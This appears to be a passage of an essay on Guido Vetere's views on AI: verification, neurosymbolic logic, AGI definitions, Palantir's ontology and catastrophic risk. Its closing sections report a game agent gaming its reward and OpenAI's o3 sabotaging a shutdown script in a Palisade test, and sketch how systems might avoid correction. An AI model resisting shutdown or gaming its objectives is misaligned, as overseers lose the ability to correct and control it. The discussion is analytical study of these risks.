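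Attardi's position has two weak points. He wrote that the literature that models learn from gives them a rich enough basis to *understand* the structure of the world, though he calls "understand" undefined. His focus on tasks also doesn't answer the warning in the letter, because reliability is part of doing a task well, and someone who can't judge an answer needs another reason to trust it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza, did not take part in the thread, but his ideas came up in it. His term "epistemia" means the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. Vetere used the term against the letter's promoters, accusing them of presenting an opinion as the truth. He hoped for a serious discussion with Nardelli, "unlike" with Quattrociocchi, and Attardi complained that Quattrociocchi publicly brands those who disagree with him as learned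 ignoramuses. These descriptions come from his opponents and don't address his argument. The weather example partly answers that argument, but only where a trustworthy source exists, the system consults it and the user can see that it did. For many questions about history, law or a person's life, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### Why he wants explicit signs

In his last message in that thread, Vetere welcomed recent "neurosymbolic" developments, which join neural networks to explicit logic or structured knowledge. He wrote that they are bringing the meaning in these systems back towards the representation of the sign, for practical reasons but also because people can criticise or audit a sign far more easily than a statistical distribution.

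Vetere expects systems to keep more and more of their factual knowledge outside the part that generates sentences. This would bring back logic "with all its merits and defects", and he hopes the linguistic sensitivity of language models will soften the defects. Separate storage makes errors easier to correct. If a publisher's system wrongly records, as a separate entry, that nobody has sent the authors the corrections to issue 12, an editor can find the entry and change it, which isn't possible when the error is spread across the weights of a neural network. Vetere also expects small models, including ones whose weights anyone can download, to be enough for the most useful applications, with quality depending largely on the data, tools and prompts around them. His company, Isagog, has a stake in this prediction.

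### A deduction with Claude

Vetere returned to the subject on his blog on 28 September 2026, in *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico* ("Neurosymbolic confessions of a language model"). He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a puzzle about a journal. An issue can come out on Friday only if the scientific review is complete and either all the authors have approved it or the editor has granted a waiver. The authors can approve it only if someone has told them about the corrections, and the editor can grant a waiver only if an independent evaluator has given a favourable opinion. Nobody told the authors about the corrections, yet the issue came out on Friday under the rules. Vetere asked which condition was met.

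Claude answered that the editor had granted a waiver, and added that the evaluator must have been favourable and the review complete. All of this is correct. When Vetere asked how it had reached the conclusion, it named the standard forms of inference and pointed out that every rule states a necessary condition, so one can reason backwards from publication. When asked about tools, it said it had used no web search, code or logic solver. Vetere concluded that a model can formally guarantee correctness only if it can come out of "obscurity" and express itself in symbols.

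The conclusion is about guarantees, and the conversation contains no mistake for a solver to correct. Estimating how often a model gets such puzzles wrong would require testing it on many of them, with varying numbers of rules, and comparing its answers with a solver's.

Claude's account of itself is also weak evidence of how it works. Claude's statement about tools is easy to check if the harness keeps a record. Its description of the inference is a valid argument for the answer, but the model wrote it in response to a later question. A model that has learned from logic textbooks could give the same explanation whatever process produced the answer.

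Researchers therefore look for evidence inside the network. In May, Attardi had described to the list a method in which Anthropic researchers use one model to describe in words a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, which tests how much information it preserves. In one example, a model writing a poem planned a rhyme well before reaching it. Tesio objected that such work can show how a network computed an output, but never why.

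### What a logic checker adds

A logic checker avoids this problem because it examines the argument and ignores where the argument came from. To use one on Vetere's puzzle, let P mean that the issue came out on Friday under the rules, R that the review is complete, A that all the authors approved, D that the editor granted a waiver, C that someone told the authors about the corrections, and V that the evaluator was favourable. The rules and facts are then:

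1. P → (R ∧ (A ∨ D))
2. A → C
3. D → V
4. ¬C
5. P

The answer follows in a few steps:

6. ¬A, from 2 and 4
7. R ∧ (A ∨ D), from 1 and 5
8. D, from 6 and 7
9. V, from 3 and 8

A checker compares each step with a fixed list of permitted inferences and rejects any step that doesn't match one. Suppose a model had written, "The evaluator was favourable, so the editor granted the waiver." This reads as smoothly as the correct argument, but the step from D → V and V to D is invalid, because an editor can refuse a waiver despite a favourable opinion.

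A program can also verify the answer by checking all 64 (2⁶) combinations of true and false for the six statements. Only one combination satisfies all five premises, and in it the editor granted the waiver. Without premise 5, that the issue came out, seven combinations remain, and in four of them there was no waiver. So the answer depends on premise 5, but a reader of Claude's fluent explanation might not notice this.

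In a harness, the checker can be one more tool. The model translates the problem into formulas and proposes a proof, the checker reports any faulty step, and the model tries again. Vetere's two proposals of 2026 can be combined in this way, though his conclusion slightly overstates what the model must do. A guarantee requires the problem to be written in symbols, but a person or another program could write it instead of the model.

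The checker can't tell whether the formulas match the rules. If the model read "only if" as "if", premise 1 would become (R ∧ (A ∨ D)) → P, and the checker would correctly report that the waiver doesn't follow from the formulas, even though it would follow from a correct translation. It also can't check whether somebody actually emailed the authors. Vetere knows the difficulty of translating rules into formulas well, since he and his colleagues on Senso Comune held that word meanings are too vague to serve as logical predicates. A rule that requires the "approval of all authors" leaves open whether silence counts as approval, and someone has to decide this to write the formula.

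Mathematics is the field most favourable to Vetere's conclusion, because its terms have exact definitions. Mathematicians already use proof assistants such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, wrote Lean proofs for three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models can therefore do what Vetere asks of them on problems far harder than his puzzle. But people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a mathematician still has to check that any such translation expresses the intended theorem.

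## His views on general intelligence, catastrophic risk, corporate power and regulation

Vetere attacked the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 2026 blog post, *Sputiamo sull'AGI* ("Let's spit on AGI"). The title adapts *Sputiamo su Hegel* ("Let's spit on Hegel"), a 1970 text by the Italian feminist Carla Lonzi. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary, and Vetere thinks the variation is revealing.

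Lonzi's target was a famous passage in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other to recognise them as free. The one who gives in for fear of death becomes the servant, and the other becomes the master. But the victory doesn't satisfy the master, because the recognition comes from someone he doesn't respect. The servant gradually discovers his own powers by working on things. Many later thinkers, especially Marxists, took this as a model of how oppressed people free themselves. Lonzi thought it didn't concern her, because Hegel had given women no part in it. Vetere says that besides the servant and the master, there was also the spit of those left out of the scene.

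Vetere takes from Lonzi the idea that one can refuse the terms of a debate. He questions whether "AGI" names something definite, which people usually assume when they argue about when it will arrive or whether it will be good for us. He objects to the word "general" and to the meaning companies have given it. His arguments don't show that AGI is impossible, and he readily accepts that current systems perform extraordinarily well at many tasks, including translation, programming and mathematics.

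### Three definitions of "general"

Vetere writes that "general" is the obscure word in "artificial general intelligence". He considers "artificial" clear enough, and says philosophers have argued about "intelligence" for centuries with a decent set of concepts. He traces "general" through three definitions.

The first comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined machine intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their score for an agent π is

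Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024.

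Vetere points out that nobody can compute this score exactly. It depends on K, and no program can work out K for every string of symbols. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But the short program would itself be a description of that string, and much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can approximate the score, but Vetere says it gives us no practical way of recognising that AGI has arrived. Even with an exact score, somebody would still have to decide how high it must be to count as AGI.

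The second definition is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vetere writes that this definition moved generality out of mathematics and into the workshop. On the usual reading, it leaves out unpaid work such as raising children, which makes the reference to Lonzi more apt than it first seems.

The third was a figure in a contract. At the end of 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could produce at least $100 billion in total profits. Vetere concludes that "general" had slid in three steps from the theory of computation to paid work and then to profit. He says this slide is the real content of the term, and that it comes dangerously close to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. This fits his 2023 objection that bullshit requires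 intentions, since the people who run companies have intentions.

The slide itself is less convincing. Legg and Hutter wanted a theory, OpenAI's Charter states a company's mission, and the profit figure determined when certain contractual rights would change. Lawyers prefer a number that an accountant can check, and choosing one doesn't commit them to a view of what intelligence is. Later events don't show a steady move toward defining AGI by profit either. In 2023 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

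Vetere is right, however, that the definitions differ greatly. A company could pass the profit threshold with a very good product that does only a few jobs, and a system could outperform people at most work while its owner lost money. Anyone who says AGI is two years away should therefore say which definition they mean.

### How many skills make a general intelligence?

Vetere's other argument starts from how AI systems get their results. He lists training on text, further training with rewards, selected data, extra computing time for each answer, search, programs that verify answers, memory and external tools. The language model is usually the foundation, he writes, but the whole system produces the result. This is a better description than the one he gave on the Nexa list in May, when he said the model only polishes the wording at the end.

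He expects the objection that people are like this too, since nobody proves theorems without years of training. He accepts it, and then asks, if generality is just a sum of particular skills, which skill turns a collection of them into a general intelligence.

He compares this with the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to make it one. If we keep repeating that step, we conclude that a million grains aren't a heap either. That is false, so something is wrong with the step, but nobody can point to the grain where it fails.

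The paradox shows that there may be no exact day on which AGI arrives, but not that the word is useless. Vetere accepts this when he writes that people can use a vague word that has no natural boundary. Just as a million grains are a heap, a system that did nearly all intellectual work better than people would be a general intelligence under most definitions.

His question about the missing skill also has an answer. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, no list of abilities, however long, shows that a system is general. The test is how quickly it learns something that isn't on the list. This definition of "general" doesn't depend on profit, although generality is still a matter of degree.

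Vagueness matters most when something has to happen at a definite point, such as the end of a contract or the start of a legal duty. Someone then has to draw the line, and a company with money at stake has a reason to draw it in its own favor. Vetere's complaint about AGI is strongest in these cases, and it resembles a worry about private power that he had expressed almost four years earlier.

### One company as everyone's judge

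Vetere's December 2022 essay, which opens with ChatGPT confusing Prosdocimo with Figaro, turns to politics at the end. He was not fond of Google, whose search engine he said had become a "tentacular" monopoly. But unlike a system that answers questions, a search engine leaves its readers to judge the results, as he had noted.

Vetere thought this was dangerous because much of what people present as knowledge is somebody's belief, "a social construction" whose foundations are always open to dispute. The best models also required so much data, computing power and energy that only a few organisations could make full use of the technique. He warned against those who want to gather the judgement of all humanity in a single place under private control, and wrote that they would get only an empty combination of zeros and ones, not judgement.

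Concentration could be harmful even if the answers were good. If 1,000 people each look into a question on their own, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong, about 100 will be wrong and the other 900 can correct them. If they all ask the same system, which is wrong only 5% of the time, the average person makes half as many mistakes. But on one question in twenty, all 1,000 are wrong together and nobody in the group can notice.

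Real readers are less independent than this, since they often rely on the same newspapers or the same first page of search results. A single judge for everybody has also become less likely since 2022, because several companies now compete, people can download capable models and run them themselves, and many systems link to their sources. These changes help less if the competing models were trained on much the same texts and make the same mistakes, or if users rarely open the links.

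Vetere's claim that the judgement would be empty has held up less well than his claim about concentration, which doesn't depend on it. People might eventually stop trusting AI systems that judged badly, but they have more reason to rely on better systems, which gives more influence to whoever controls those systems.

### Palantir and the ownership of concepts

Vetere's most detailed criticism of a company concerns Palantir, an American firm that builds data systems for businesses, armies and intelligence agencies. In a March 2026 blog post, he called it little short of SPECTRE, the criminal organisation in the James Bond stories. His post of 29 July, *L'ontologia della pietra veggente* (2026) ("The ontology of the seeing stone"), is more technical and fairer.

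Palantir takes its name from the seeing stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Vetere recalls that the stones showed only true things, but whoever controlled one could choose which truths to show. Denethor, the steward of Gondor, despaired because he saw a selection of true facts. Vetere thinks this is a reason to ask questions about the "Ontology" that Palantir puts at the centre of its strategy.

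Palantir's Ontology is a model of a customer's organisation, made of objects, the links between them and the actions that people or programs can take. A partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA lets NVIDIA's open Nemotron models work on top of it. Vetere sees real merit in this because the language models have to refer to defined entities and can affect the world only through defined actions, which the system limits and records. An organisation can then trace what happened and who was responsible, although this doesn't explain the model's reasoning step by step. He calls it progress for civilisation compared with a neural "oracle" that answers everything without accounting for its answers.

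His objection is that Palantir's product is hardly an ontology in the usual computing sense. Researchers have developed open standards for ontologies, such as the Web Ontology Language (OWL), with public rules about what follows from what. A hospital could write, for example:

Surgeon ⊑ Doctor

Doctor ⊑ Employee

Surgeon(Anna)

The first two lines mean that every surgeon is a doctor and every doctor is an employee. The third means that Anna is a surgeon. Any program that follows the standard, whichever company made it, will conclude that Anna is an employee. In Palantir's system, according to Vetere, the logic is in functions and actions that run only on Palantir's platform. The system doesn't make this kind of deduction automatically, and customers can't export the representation to another company's platform.

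A hospital that wanted to leave could presumably take its staff and patient records, but it would have to rebuild the rules about who may do what and every program that depends on them. Vetere writes that dependence on a supplier has moved from software to the concepts an organisation uses to describe itself. In his view, the ontology becomes "a prison" instead of an agreement about meaning that people can always renegotiate.

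He concludes that Palantir and NVIDIA have opened the wrong part of the system. NVIDIA's models are open, while Palantir keeps the layer of concepts, the ontology, closed and so keeps the power to define what exists and what people can do. He would prefer the reverse. He thinks an organisation should always be able to replace the model, even a proprietary one, and to revise its ontology with as little disruption as possible to the programs that use it.

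Vetere also says that the architecture doesn't make the models interchangeable. That is doubtful, since Palantir offers its customers models from several companies, but his criticism of the closed layer doesn't depend on that claim. Here too, his own company has a stake in the argument. Open standards also solve less than he implies. A hospital could write its ontology in OWL and still be stuck with a supplier whose programs nobody else can maintain.

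Vetere notes that Palantir often talks about sovereignty, a word that European politicians use for independence from foreign technology. His preference for replaceable models and revisable concepts suggests a practical test of sovereignty, which is whether users can replace the model and revise the concepts. By this test, a ministry that rents an American model but owns its ontology could be more independent than one that runs an open model inside a sealed platform. Il manifesto's MeMa does well on both criteria. However, the test leaves out chips and electricity, and the ability to switch suppliers is little help to a country if one foreign government can cut off all of them.

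### Fear of machines and loss of control

Vetere comments much less on catastrophic risk. The titles and opening lines of his blog posts from December 2025 to July 2026 don't mention human extinction, a pause in AI development, the EU AI Act or Italy's 2025 law on AI. That is weak evidence about his opinions, since he also writes elsewhere.

The closest Vetere comes to commenting on the subject is in a message of October 2024 about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In a Nexa list thread named after the essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Vetere (2024) wrote that it alternated between humanistic good sense and "the usual scientistic naiveties". He found it "more disturbing than reassuring". He wrote only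 a few lines and didn't explain what disturbed him, so it is unclear whether he was worried about the machines, the company or the faith in progress.

Vetere opens his book *Intelligenze aliene* ("Alien intelligences", new edition 2026) by recalling that AI began as a field in 1956, the year of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, aliens replace sleeping people with perfect copies. The aliens are impersonal, unfeeling and guided by remote forces, as Senator Joseph McCarthy imagined communists to be. The journalist Luca De Biase quotes this opening in his review, *Guido Vetere e la libertà di scelta nel mondo dell'AI* (2026), and reads it as the start of a criticism of people who treat machines as if they were human.

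The criticism is useful against stories in which a computer wakes up and starts to hate us. But the case for taking loss of control seriously assumes a system that is good at finding actions that score well on some measure, and a difference between that measure and what people want. The system doesn't have to hate anyone or understand language as humans do. Continuing to run, getting more resources and avoiding correction are useful for many goals, so a sufficiently capable system might do these things without being asked, and people might not be able to undo the results.

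OpenAI gave a harmless demonstration of the first part in 2016, when it trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers rewarded it for scoring points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and expected it to finish the race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although nobody would say the program understood boats, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, even while catching fire and crashing into other boats.

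A 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade comes closer to loss of control. Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 some simple maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer before it had finished. Even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks may also teach it to remove obstacles, even if it has no fear of being shut down. The experiment was artificial, and it doesn't show that a model could resist people who were determined to stop it. That depends on how capable systems become and how well people guard them, and Vetere's arguments about meaning aren't relevant to either.

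His argument about AGI doesn't rule out the danger either. A system that could break into computers and copy itself would be hard to stop whether or not anyone called it general. If results should be attributed to the whole contraption, as Vetere says, then accidents should be too. A model that can only write text has fewer ways to cause harm than one whose harness lets it run programs and send messages.

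Palantir's design, which Vetere praises, suggests a partial safeguard. A model that can act only through a fixed list of actions, each of them recorded, has fewer ways to do damage, and people have a better chance of noticing any that it does. But a series of permitted actions can still produce a result nobody wanted. For example, a hospital's system that is allowed to move appointments and close empty clinics could move all of a clinic's appointments elsewhere and then close it. Each entry in the record would look normal, so somebody would have to read them together to see the problem.
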